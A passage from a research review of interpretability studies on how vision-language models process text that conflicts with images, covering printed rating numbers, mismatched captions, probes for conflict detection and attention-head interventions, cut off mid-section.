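In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) created text–image conflicts by printing "Rate this image as X/10" on 700 Google Street View images, 50 from each of 14 cities. Each image had six versions, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The text was black on a white background and placed at random. Six models of 4 to 8 billion parameters had to score the visual appeal of all 4,200 images from 0 to 10. Because appeal has no correct value, the printed number can conflict only with the score the model gives the same photograph without the number.

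Shalankin measures the influence of the number by the share of score variance that it explains:

η² = (variation between the groups with different numbers) / (total variation)

η² would be close to 0 if a model ignored the printed number and 1 if every score equalled that number. η² ranged from 0.18 for Gemma 4 E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the average shift in score ranged from 0.63 to 2.42 points.

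When asked for a score without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B copied the printed number exactly for every image marked 2, 4, 6 or 8, even though the 700 photographs were taken in places as far apart as Lagos and Tokyo. A printed 8 raised the score by 3.37 points on average, so the same photographs must have averaged about 4.6 without it. MiniCPM-V-4 was less affected. A printed 0 lowered its scores by 1.93 points, and a printed 8 raised them by 1.04.

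"Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, so a model that answers 8 may be obeying it, regardless of what it registers about the street. Shalankin tried three other wordings on three models. "Score: 8/10" was the most effective wording overall and led Qwen3-VL-4B to copy the number too. "Another person rated this 8/10" was generally the weakest, and a bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma 4. Since "Score: 8/10" gives no order, obedience cannot be the whole explanation, but a model might still treat that text as the answer it is supposed to return.

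To check whether the scores depend on the photographs, Shalankin blurred and compressed them. The strongest blur lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's scores by 2.15 points, so that model's scores do depend on the image. According to the abstract, the printed numbers have 2.5 times the effect of severe degradation, but this is the ratio of their average shift, 2.09 points, to the average for mild and severe degradation combined, 0.85 points. The strongest blur alone had about the same effect as the printed numbers.

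Prompting the models to analyse the image step by step before scoring it did not remove the printed number's influence. Scores correlated substantially with the number under both this prompt and the direct one. On photographs without a number, reasoning made the scores more stable. Two set-ups that differed by 0.70 points under the direct prompt averaged 4.90 and 4.93 with reasoning. Reasoning helps in Shi's experiments because it repeats text that contains the right answer, but here it would only repeat the misleading number. Shalankin doesn't say how often the reasoning mentioned the printed rating or objected to it, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the models reported the conflict.

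### What the two probes read

Shalankin trained probes on the hidden states of every layer in five of the models. The remaining model, Qwen3-VL-8B, copied the number most faithfully, but its hidden states were not examined because it was accessible only through an interface that does not expose its activations.

One probe classified images by which of the six numbers was on them, with a chance level of 16.7%. Its accuracy jumped to between 94% and 99.8% between layers 4 and 12, depending on the model, and eventually reached at least 99.95% in all five models. Its errors at intermediate layers tended to be between neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 6, which suggests that the hidden states partly encode the numbers' order. Shalankin notes that distinguishing six fixed lines of text does not prove that the model has read them.

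The other probe used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict a score from the hidden states for photographs without a number. R² measures the share of the variation in scores that the probe predicts.

| Model | Layer where accuracy on the number levels off | Layer where the score is most predictable | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 12 | 16 | 0.81 |
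| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14 | 21 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12 | 29 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 34 | 0.85 |

Shalankin concludes that reading the number and representing visual quality are distinct abilities that develop at different depths. In four of the five models, the score was most predictable some layers after accuracy on the number levelled off. In Gemma 3, both happened at layer 34, although Shalankin claims a difference for all five models.

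"Visual quality" also overstates what the second probe predicts, which is the models' own scores, since the study has no human ratings. A model's forthcoming answer should become easier to predict in layers closer to the output, whether or not a separate estimate of quality exists. At the layer where accuracy on the number levelled off, R² for the scores was already about 0.73 in Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM. The difference in depth is therefore a matter of degree and weak evidence for two separate processes.

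### Does the model's own estimate survive?

The probes cannot establish whether this experiment shows an unreported disagreement, in which Qwen3-VL-4B internally rates a street at 5, registers the printed 8, and outputs 8. Shalankin trained the score probe on photographs without a printed number and reports no test of it on photographs with one. The published results fit three possibilities. The printed number might leave the model's own estimate intact and override it near the output, change the estimate early on, or prevent the model from forming one at all.

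At every layer, Shalankin computed the cosine similarity between the whole hidden states for a photograph with and without a number printed on it. In Gemma 3, the similarity was 0.983 at the first layer and peaked at 0.999 at layer 15. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it fell from 0.87 at layer 6 to 0.099 at layer 7, where a probe first identified the number reliably, and later recovered to 0.851.

The high similarity values do not establish that the information about the street survives. Hidden states for unrelated images can be very similar if they share a large common component, and the study gives no baseline for unrelated images. Small differences can also matter. At layer 12 of Gemma 3, the printed number hardly changes the overall direction of the hidden state, yet a probe could already identify the number 98.3% of the time. The score might likewise depend on a small part of the state that the number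 changes.

Shalankin's images would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train a probe only on the photographs marked 8 to predict the score the model gave each one without the number. If the probe worked on photographs it had not seen, the hidden states would still contain the information behind the original score, even where the model always answers 8. Applying the existing probe to marked photographs would be less conclusive, since it could fail simply because the white box and its text shift the hidden states away from those it was trained on.

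Even success would not reveal a mismatch signal. A probe for one would do better to target the size of the difference between the printed number and the model's own score than the signed difference. The signed difference is a weighted sum of the two values, so a linear probe could compute it even if the model stored them separately and never compared them. The size of the difference follows another pattern. For a street that the model would rate at 5, a printed 0 and a printed 10 are both far off, while 4 and 6 are close. As with the balanced set of clocks and taxis, no weighted sum of two separately stored values can follow that pattern.

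### The nearest thing to a mismatch probe

Researchers have trained probes to detect mismatches between images and typed captions. One example is the consistency probe in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025). A limited search found no study that trains such a probe on text rendered in the image. The closest substitutes come from versions of the Stroop test, in which colour words appear in ink of a different colour.

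Some VLMs mention both sides of such a conflict. Teker and colleagues asked six open models "What color is the word in this image?" BLIP-2 named both the word and the ink in 31.1% of the conflicting images, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". Kosmos-2 never named the ink, and LLaVA named it in 54.4%. BLIP-2's answers contain the information needed to notice the conflict, but they don't report it, because they don't state that the word and ink disagree. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink in 60.0% of the conflicting images when asked only for the ink colour, but in 31.1% when a longer prompt told it to ignore the written word.

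Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for internal features that respond to the conflict itself. Each image contained two colour words, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. In 12 of 13 VLMs, the correct second colour was more probable when the first word had also conflicted with its ink. Psychologists call a similar effect in people conflict adaptation. If the first conflict affects performance on the second, the model must carry over some trace of it, though Hu notes that a first conflict may instead simply make the task clearer.

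Hu looked for such a trace in InternVL 3.5 4B using transcoders, which break activations down into many separate features, as the sparse dictionaries in the work on CLIP do. Hu averaged the features over images in which both words conflicted with their ink, then subtracted the average over images in which only the second did. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active after a first conflict. Setting these features to zero raised the error rate on the second colour from 2.5% to 20.8% when both words conflicted and from 17.5% to 59.2% when only the second did. The rate hardly changed when the second word matched its ink.

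Whether these features represent conflict is less certain. When word and ink match, a model can answer correctly by reading the word, so damage to its ability to name ink colours would show up mainly on conflicting words. The comparison between images with one and two conflicts is also confounded by the number of colours. Hu never repeated a colour across the two words, so an image with two conflicts involves four colours and an image with one involves three. Features that respond to the number of colours would pass the same test. Hu found that the features are active in many unrelated contexts and have no clear meaning, and suggests that they serve a general function. After their removal, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which looks more like a general disruption of the task than the loss of a conflict detector.

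## Captions that contradict pictures: a probe for consistency

Typed captions make a mismatch probe easier to build because researchers can pair any caption with any photograph without editing the image. Tianze Hua, Tian Yun and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University trained such a probe for *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* In all their conflicts, the text is in the prompt, so the results may not hold for the sticky note.

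### Two sources, one question

The team took photographs from five labelled datasets and gave each a caption naming a randomly chosen wrong class, such as "This is an image of a deer" for a horse. Four of the datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC) have between 10 and 100 object classes. The fifth, CUB-Color, contains birds with one main colour, and its false captions name another colour. Each prompt contained a question about either the image or the caption, such as "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" It also included five possible answers, among them the correct class for the image and the one named in the caption, and an instruction to reply with a single word or phrase.

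The four models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, have about 7 billion parameters each. Almost all of them did worse on every dataset than when they received only the source that the question was about, and most wrong answers named the class from the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image. Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern on the CIFAR datasets, where it named the image's class for only 34.5% of CIFAR-10 pairs and 31.4% of CIFAR-100 pairs, but the caption's class for more than 98% of both. Its accuracy on Pascal VOC was much more even, at 91.7% on images and 86.0% on captions.

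These results qualify the "blind faith in text" that Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in ten VLMs on vision-centred tasks in *Words or Vision*. A test that asks only about the image can reveal too much reliance on text, but not too much reliance on the image. Image quality also affects which source a model follows. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred photographs until Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the image alone fell from 85% to 65%. When the prompt included contradictory text, the same blur cut the model's image-following answers from 47% to 3%. Qwen2.5-VL may follow the caption on CIFAR partly because the photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels.

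### Probing for each source and for the mismatch

Hua, Yun and Pavlick considered three explanations for the errors. The model might lose the information from one source, it might fail to register that the sources disagree, or its hidden states might favour the wrong source.

They tested the first explanation by training one linear probe to predict the image's class and another to predict the caption's, using only conflicting pairs. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the early layers in all four models, whether the question was about the image or the caption, so lost information cannot explain the errors on that dataset.

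The *consistency probe* tests the second explanation. It learns from matching and mismatching pairs to predict whether the caption fits the image. On Pascal VOC, its accuracy rose from layer to layer and approached 1.0 in the last layers of every model. The probe always peaked in a later layer than the single-source probes, as one would expect if the model first identifies the two classes and then relates them.

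The probe could not be this accurate if the model merely stored the two classes side by side. As with the clocks and taxis, a linear probe that accepted both matching pairs of any two classes would also have to accept at least one of the two mismatching pairs. With equally common classes and equal numbers of matches and mismatches, its accuracy could not exceed 75%, even if it rejected some of the matches.

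Pascal VOC doesn't quite meet these conditions, because some of its classes are much more common than others. The false captions name all the wrong classes equally often, so a caption that names a common class is more likely to be true. A probe could exploit that without using the image. But the probe also scored close to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, where the classes are equal in size.

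### Classes the probe had not seen

A probe might also memorize particular combinations, such as "horse with deer is a mismatch", instead of learning to detect mismatches in general. To check this, the team divided each dataset's classes into three groups and trained the probe on pairs from two of them. They tested it on new pairs from the same two groups, on pairs from the held-out group, and on mixed pairs with one familiar and one held-out class.

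In the middle layers, the probe was as accurate on held-out classes as on familiar ones, which it could not have been by relying on a memorised list. Its accuracy on held-out classes dropped slightly towards the last layers. The middle layers therefore provide the best evidence for a general mismatch signal, even though accuracy on familiar classes is highest near the output.

Mixed pairs are always mismatches, and the probe's accuracy on them started at 0% in the early layers. The team suspects that the probe was biased towards answering "consistent". The same bias would explain why accuracy in the earliest layers was higher on held-out classes than on familiar ones. If the team took a set of pairs split evenly between matches and mismatches and sorted it by class, about 75% of the held-out pairs would be matches, compared with about 60% of the familiar pairs, so a probe that always answered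 "consistent" would do better on the held-out classes.

The test does not rule out that the probe detects a side effect of the mismatch, such as uncertainty. The model may be less certain of its answer when the caption and image support different ones, and a probe for uncertainty would also work on new classes. Blurred photographs with correct captions could help separate the two explanations, since a probe for disagreement should still classify them as consistent.

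The probe scored close to 1.0 on familiar classes in every dataset except CUB-Color. Getting a bird's colour wrong is a subtler error than calling a car a horse, so the near-perfect results may hold only for blatant mismatches.

### Which source dominates the hidden states

For the third explanation, the team measured how strongly each source shapes the hidden states. They ran K-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, on the hidden states of the conflicting pairs, with as many clusters as classes. They then compared the clusters with the image classes and with the caption classes, using the V-measure:

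V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity, h, is 1 if every cluster contains only one class, and completeness, c, is 1 if all members of each class fall into the same cluster. If the photographs of each class, such as dogs, form their own cluster whatever their captions, V is high for the image classes and low for the caption classes.

On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters followed whichever source the question was about, but on CIFAR-100 they followed the caption even when the question was about the image. For image questions, the last-layer V-measure for the requested source minus that for the other source was 0.567 on Pascal VOC and −0.277 on CIFAR-100. Across all combinations of model, dataset and question, this difference correlated with accuracy at r = 0.94.

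Such a high correlation is not very surprising. The model computes its answer directly from the last layer, so hidden states that lead to the same answer should lie close together there. The clusters may therefore reflect only the answer the model is about to give. However, the measure does show that a probe can easily read a source that accounts for little of the variation between hidden states.

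### Router heads and promotion heads

The team then looked for attention heads that determine whether the model's answer follows the image or the caption. They took 100 conflicting image–caption pairs from Pascal VOC, asked Qwen2.5-VL about the image and about the caption, and multiplied one head's output at the last token by a factor α between −10 and 10, where α = 1 leaves the output unchanged.

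Two types of head stood out. Scaling up a *router head* makes the model answer more often from the requested source, whether that is the image or the caption. Scaling up a *promotion head* makes the model favour one source regardless of the question. The responses to α were often noisy, so the paper reports only the clearest cases.

To see whether these effects carry over, the team multiplied the output of three heads by 10 on all five datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

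| Dataset | Question about | No change | Router head | Image promotion head | Caption promotion head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | image | 31.4 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet100 | image | 88.3 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| CUB-Color | image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| Pascal VOC | caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
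| CIFAR-10 | caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | caption | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet100 | caption | 86.6 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 95.2 |
| CUB-Color | caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

The promotion heads had the expected effect in every row. The router head's effect was weaker and less consistent. It helped with both questions on Pascal VOC and ImageNet100, but it lowered accuracy on CUB-Color captions by 4.9 points. Qwen2.5-VL was still wrong on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images even with the head at ten times its normal strength. The team chose these heads because scaling them improved performance on Pascal VOC, so the other four datasets are the fairer test.

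Scaling the heads also changed the clusters. Scaling the router head raised the V-measure gap in nine of the ten conditions. One of the nine was CUB-Color captions, where accuracy fell, so a larger gap doesn't always come with higher accuracy.

Later work casts doubt on how much a shared router contributes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Instruction Anchor*, 2026) also studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B with conflicting images and typed text, but altered attention heads at the instruction tokens. Silencing the 40 heads that contributed most to following the text, about 5% of the total, cut compliance with instructions to follow the text by around 60 points. The heads for following the image were largely different, and silencing only the heads that served both purposes had almost no effect.

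Pan and colleagues add a control that the scaling experiment lacks. They ranked heads by activation patching on just 10 examples, inserting each head's output from an image-only run and from a text-only run into the conflicting run. They then shifted the attention of the top 30 heads towards one source. On Qwen3-VL-8B, shifting attention towards the image raised image-following answers from 47% to 80%, and shifting it towards the text raised text-following answers from 42% to 87%. Changing 30 randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, and changing all of the model's more than 1,000 heads did no better than changing the top 30. At the strength they used, though, the most influential heads can draw practically nothing from the other source. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on information passing through these heads, but not that the heads weigh one source against the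 other.

A router head could pass on the requested source's answer without any mismatch signal, since it needs only the question and the two sources. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates detecting a conflict from resolving it, and by that distinction router heads belong to resolution. Some heads may respond to the conflict itself. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) finds heads in five open models that counteract a false premise in the question, and uses their activity to detect conflicts.

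### Keeping track of which source said what

A model that reports "the caption says deer, but the image shows a horse" has to know more than that two classes disagree. It must also keep track of which class came from which input. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested this ability in 11 VLMs, again with typed captions. They paired photographs with captions of unrelated scenes and asked for a short description of either the image or the caption. Another AI model judged whether each answer matched the image, the text or neither. Their measure, *selectivity*, ignores the answers that match neither:

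selectivity = share from the requested source − share from the other source

The score is 1 if the model always uses the right source, 0 if it uses both equally often, and −1 if it always uses the wrong one. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models were much less reliable, and InstructBLIP scored below zero.

A model could tell the sources apart by their labels, since the word "Caption:" precedes the caption and some models place special marker tokens around the image. It could also use content, because image and text tokens already differ greatly when they enter the language model. Hua and colleagues removed or swapped the labels in three of the best models. Answers about the image stayed accurate, but selectivity for the caption fell to about zero. When they called the same sentence "text" instead of "caption", changing the labels had little effect. This is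 plausibly because any typed words count as text, while only the label distinguishes a caption from the rest of the prompt.

The label's influence spreads to the words after it. The team saved the hidden states of the image and caption tokens from a normal run and inserted them into a run without labels. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this brought selectivity for the caption back up from near zero to around 0.6. The caption's own tokens must therefore carry some information about where they came from.

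Adding trained vectors to the label tokens in early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B also made the model confuse the sources. Selectivity fell close to −1, meaning the model described the caption when asked about the image and vice versa. The answers lost much of their grammar ("A of food on table"), so the vectors disrupted more than source tracking. Vectors at the first or last token of the prompt had weaker but still substantial effects in two of the three models.

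Source tracking may be harder for the clock with the note, because the object and the word both arrive as image tokens, with no label to separate them. One of the paper's examples shows the kind of confusion that can result. The photograph includes a building with a motto on its front, and the typed caption describes a woman cooking. When asked what the caption said, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered with the motto, "pain is temporary, quitting lasts forever".

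### What a one-source question can show

The biggest limitation of the consistency experiment is its prompt. The prompt was "What is in the image?", so a model that answers "horse" without mentioning the false caption has followed the instruction. The five answer options also didn't include "They disagree". A model's failure to mention the conflict is therefore not evidence that it withheld what it had registered. A test of reporting has to ask about the mismatch, as *GAVEL* (2026) does by having models explain what is wrong with a caption and locate the evidence in the image.

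The model's wrong answers are more informative than its not mentioning the conflict. Qwen2.5-VL failed to name the image's class for 65.5% of the CIFAR-10 conflicts, while the consistency probe was right about nearly all pairs from that dataset. The hidden states must therefore have contained the mismatch signal in most of the cases the model got wrong, so the signal is not enough to prevent the error. Hua, Yun and Pavlick scaled heads but did not strengthen or erase the direction that the probe reads, so the signal may have no effect on the answer at all. Even if it has one, it indicates only that the image and caption disagree, not which of them the question is about.

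Models sometimes mention a conflict without being asked. In the 2026 study, InternVL3-14B had to describe a caption about people in a supermarket. It did, then added that the image showed pizzas and had no direct connection with the caption. The judge could choose only between image, text and neither, so Hua and colleagues counted this answer as correct, just like one that never mentioned the picture.

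## Coloured shapes with wrong captions: detecting a conflict and settling it

When a model is shown a blue circle with the typed caption "an image of a red circle" and answers "red", it may have failed to register the conflict, or it may have registered it and followed the caption anyway. Registering the conflict is called conflict *detection*, and choosing which source to follow is called conflict *resolution*. Trang Nguyen, Jackson Michaels, Madalina Fiterau and David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried to distinguish the two in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*. In their experiments, the misleading text is always in the text prompt.

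The images are deliberately simple. Each is 256 × 256 pixels and shows a circle, square, triangle, diamond or star in one of eight colours, at a random position and size. The caption gives the shape one of the seven other colours. That makes 280 combinations, with 20 samples of each, or 5,600 images. With photographs, a model might fail to recognise the object, fall back on general knowledge (fire engines are red) or find the question hard. Simple coloured shapes mostly avoid these problems, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from the conflict itself.

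The team tested BLIP-2 and two LLaVA-OneVision models, which differed greatly in how often they followed the image. They chose LLaVA-OneVision-7B for closer study because it was the most evenly split between following the image and following the caption. A model that nearly always repeats the caption would give too few image-following answers to compare with the text-following ones. All the internal results therefore come from one model and may not hold for models with a strong preference.

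### What a changed answer leaves open

If switching off an attention head changes a model's answer from "red" to "blue", the head may have carried the word "red" from the caption, so without it the model has no conflict to detect. The head may instead have helped compare the caption with the picture. Or the model may still detect the conflict but settle it differently. The output alone can't distinguish these cases. An unchanged answer also doesn't show whether the model registered the conflict, because it can answer "red" either way.

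This limits what many causal experiments can show. For example, when Pan and colleagues patched heads, they measured how much the gap between the scores of the image's answer and the text's answer changed. This shows that a head affects which source the model favours, but not whether the model still registers a conflict. The same limit applies to the answer flips in *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*.

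Pan and colleagues also built a conflict detector. It runs the model once with only the image and once with only the text, then compares the scores of the words that rank highest in either run. Low similarity indicates a conflict. This method doesn't read the model's own detection of the conflict either, so it can work even if the model registers nothing when it receives both sources together.

Nguyen and colleagues propose using a linear probe as a second measure, alongside the answer, but have not yet tried it. If switching off a head changes the answer while the probe still gives a 95% probability of conflict, the head probably helps resolve the conflict. If the probe's estimate drops, the head may help detect the conflict, or the intervention may have pushed the hidden states outside the range on which the probe was trained. The test only works for heads that act before the layer the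 probe reads.

### Three shortcuts for the probe

The team trained probes at every layer to predict from the last token whether a sample contained a conflict. They used lasso logistic regression, which penalises large weights so that many become exactly zero. One probe took the hidden state as input, another took what the attention heads add to it at that layer, and a third took what the MLP (a small network that processes each token separately) adds.

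A probe could score well by memorising which colour pairs conflict, such as blue with red. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained their probe on some colours and tested it on others.

The probe could also detect only whether the caption contains a colour word. To prevent this, the samples without a conflict include captions with no colour ("an image of a circle") and captions with the correct colour ("an image of a blue circle"). A probe that treated every colour word as a conflict would misclassify the captions with the correct colour.

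The remaining shortcut is to count colours, since a conflicting sample involves two (blue in the picture and red in the caption) and a sample with a correct caption involves only one. To rule out this shortcut, some samples without a conflict have a caption that gives a colour to a different shape, such as a red square. These samples also involve two colours, but the caption makes no claim about the circle's colour.

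Because of this control, the probe also has to learn to detect a disagreement about the answer and ignore other errors in the caption. "An image of a red square" is a false description of a blue circle, so it would be a mismatch for Hua, Yun and Pavlick's consistency probe. Nguyen and colleagues count it as no conflict because they study only *task-relevant* conflicts, in which the text and the image give different answers to the question.

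The controls work only if the probe does well on every type of caption. Suppose half the samples contain a conflict and the other half are divided equally among the three types without one. A probe that only detects whether the caption gives the circle a colour, right or wrong, would be wrong only on the correct captions and so would reach 83% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so a breakdown by type of caption would make the result more convincing.

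### From layer 10 onwards

All three probes reach high accuracy from layer 10 of the model's 28. The accuracy of the probe on the attention outputs declines in the last few layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that late attention may have shifted from detecting the conflict to resolving it.

The model can keep the signal despite this decline, because the hidden state also retains what earlier layers contributed. The team reports no such decline in the hidden state. Judging by the probe, information about the conflict is still there when the model produces its answer.

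### Strongest when the model is torn

The team then compared the strength of the signal with the model's confidence. They measured confidence as the probability of the image's colour minus the probability of the caption's colour. A value near 1 means the model confidently follows the image, a value near −1 means it confidently follows the caption, and 0 means the two colours are equally likely. For signal strength, they plotted the probe's estimated probability of conflict at layers 18 and 27.

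When the model was undecided between the two colours, the signal was consistently strong. When it was confident in either one, the signal was weaker on average and varied more. Even among samples with a strong signal, some answers were uncertain, some confidently favoured one colour and some the other, so detecting a conflict does not appear to determine how the model settles it.

This weakens the claim that the model has detected a conflict when it confidently gives a wrong answer. The evidence for detection is strongest when the model is undecided, which is already visible in its probabilities. It is weakest for the confident "red", the case that would matter most to someone relying on the answer. The signal varies so much there that some confident answers do come with a strong one, and the claim may well be right for those. The paper doesn't say how many there are. The team also didn't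 ask the model whether the caption and image disagree, so we don't know whether it would fail to report the conflict even when the signal is strong.

The probe's estimates also exaggerate some differences and hide others. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Raising s from 0 to 3 increases the probability from 50% to 95%, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than five points. Strong signals therefore look more alike than they are, which may partly explain why they seem consistent when the model's answer is uncertain.

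Why confident answers should have weaker signals is an open question. One possible reason is that there was less of a conflict to detect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, also paired coloured shapes with contradictory prompt text, but varied the difficulty of each source. They shrank or partly covered the shape, or replaced "blue" with a statement that the square shares its colour with a morpho butterfly's wings. They then gave the model each source alone and measured its uncertainty by the entropy H of its answer, which is 0 if all the probability is on one word and grows as the probability spreads out. The relative uncertainty of the text is

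ΔH = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

For example, if H is 0.5 for the text and 1.0 for the image, ΔH is about −0.67, so the text is the easier source for the model. In all six LLaVA and Qwen models tested, text-following answers became steadily rarer as ΔH rose. Each model had a balance point at which it followed the two sources equally often. For the Qwen models, this point was at a negative ΔH, so they followed the image more often unless the text was clearly easier. Near the balance point, the leading answer switched between the two colours from layer to layer, while far from that point the model settled on the easier source early.

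A model is uncertain when the image and the caption influence its answer about equally. When it is confident, one of them may have had so little influence that the model hardly registered a conflict. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, this could happen with very small shapes, although their images vary far less in difficulty.

Alternatively, the model may detect the conflict, settle it and then suppress the losing colour, which would weaken the signal. In that case, samples with confident answers should have a strong signal at layer 18 and a weak one at layer 27. Nguyen and colleagues plot both layers but don't follow individual samples from one to the other.

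Alternatively, the probe may simply detect uncertainty, which could also explain the consistency probe's results. None of the three controls rules this out, because their captions give the model no reason to be uncertain about the circle. A useful additional control would show turquoise circles with captions that do not mention a colour. The model might be uncertain whether the circle is blue or green, even though no text contradicts the picture.

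### Two comparisons of attention

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for attention heads involved in detecting and resolving the conflict. For each sample, they recorded how much the last token attended to the colour word in the caption and to the image tokens. To study detection, they subtracted the average attention on samples without a conflict from the average on samples with one. To study resolution, they used only samples with a conflict and compared attention when the answer followed the image with attention when it followed the text.

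In both comparisons, the differences were concentrated in a few heads, mostly after layer 15. Most of the heads that distinguished conflict from no conflict did not distinguish the two kinds of answer. When the team summed the differences in attention to the colour word across each layer's heads, the difference between conflict and no conflict peaked in an earlier layer than the difference between answers. They take this as support for two separate processes, in which the model first detects the conflict and then settles it.

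The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, but the team's poster less carefully describes distinct sets of heads as responsible for detecting and resolving conflicts. A head may attend differently to "red" in a conflict without helping to detect it, and attention may differ between the two kinds of answer because the model has already settled on one.

The layer numbers are a particular problem for the idea that these heads detect the conflict. The probe can read the conflict from layer 10, but the attention differences appear mostly after layer 15, and heads that act after the signal first appears cannot have created it. They may be responding to a conflict that earlier layers have already registered, or adding to the signal. The comparison for detection also uses different captions, so some heads may be reacting to the wording. The comparison between answers partly avoids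 this, because all its captions name a wrong colour for the shape.

### An earlier claim that decoding masks awareness

Nguyen and colleagues credit *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, with suggesting that models detect conflicts internally but that decoding masks this awareness. Decoding turns a model's probabilities into words. The 2024 paper's experiments don't test this suggestion. If they had confirmed it, the paper would be important early evidence for unreported conflicts.

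Zhang and colleagues tested how far VLMs rely on what the language model expects, regardless of the image. They removed the image or replaced it with noise, plain black or plain white, then asked about things such as the colour of a fox. LLaVA-1.5 still gave confident answers, such as "brown". Without an image, there is no visual evidence for the text to contradict. A picture of noise does conflict with the question's assumption that there is a fox, but the team did not look for any internal sign that the model registered this. They found that text tokens received more than 90% of the attention, with similar patterns for real images, noise and no image at all. If anything, this suggests that the model neglects the image, rather than that it registers a conflict without reporting it.

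Two of the paper's results do show decoding hiding better answers. One involves temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a photograph, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score rose from a previously reported 76 to about 84 when the team lowered the temperature. A lower temperature makes a model give its more probable answer more often. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, it answers "no" in 30% of cases at a temperature of 1, but in only about 1.4% at 0.2.

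The other result comes from subtracting the model's expectations. For each possible next word, the method takes the score l with the image and the score l′ without it, and computes (1 + α)l − αl′. Suppose that for a picture of a red fox, "brown" scores 5 and "red" scores 4.5, and that without the picture they score 4 and 1. With α = 1, "brown" gets 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 and "red" gets 2 × 4.5 − 1 = 8, so the answer changes to "red". When l′ was computed with a meaningless placeholder instead of the image, this method raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's total on a set of perception and reasoning tests from 929 to 1,021. The scores can therefore contain visual information that the normal answer doesn't reflect, such as evidence for "red", but this doesn't show that the model has a signal that the picture and its expectations disagree.

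*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month, is a better candidate for the masking claim. Zhao and colleagues asked seven VLMs questions that contradict the image, such as what the three cats are doing when there are only two. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted the false premise in 80% of these questions, or 37% if the prompt hinted that they might be deceptive. Yet a linear probe on the scores for the first word of its answer distinguished deceptive questions from normal ones with 92.4% accuracy. The probe was less accurate on later words, so Zhao and colleagues suggested that the model loses the information as it writes. But the probe's accuracy recovered at the marker that ends the response, so the model probably still had the information and the scores for the words in between didn't reveal it.

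The high accuracy may have little to do with the image. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe on CLIP's embeddings of the questions alone, and it was right 84.8% of the time. Image embeddings alone gave 50.3%, which is chance, and adding them to the text did not help. GPT-4 wrote the deceptive and normal questions separately, and their wording was apparently enough to tell most of them apart. The LLaVA probe beat the text-only probe by about eight points, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that even this gain may reflect LLaVA's better grasp of language. They call for datasets in which neither text nor image is enough on its own, and the coloured shapes come much closer to meeting that requirement.

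Zhao and colleagues also used the probe to make models report the problem. When the probe flagged a question, they started the model's answer with an apology that the question was inconsistent with the image, added "because", and let the model continue. Asked about green teddy bears on a sled, MiniGPT-4 completed the sentence by claiming that there was no image, which did not explain the inconsistency.

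## Film clips with a false detail and blanked images: registered but not reported

In the coloured-shapes experiments, nobody asked the model whether the caption and the picture disagreed. Two studies from 2026 give models a chance to report a problem. One puts a false detail into questions about film clips and includes answer options that reject it. The other replaces the photograph with a black image and checks whether the model mentions this. In both studies, the misleading words are in the typed question rather than rendered in the image.

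### The maroon shirt

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested "omnimodal" models, which take video and sound as well as text. (The first author is not the Trang Nguyen of the coloured-shapes study.) Its benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film scenes, each one to five minutes long. Each scene has two questions about something visible and two about something audible. One question in each pair describes the scene correctly, and the other changes a single detail.

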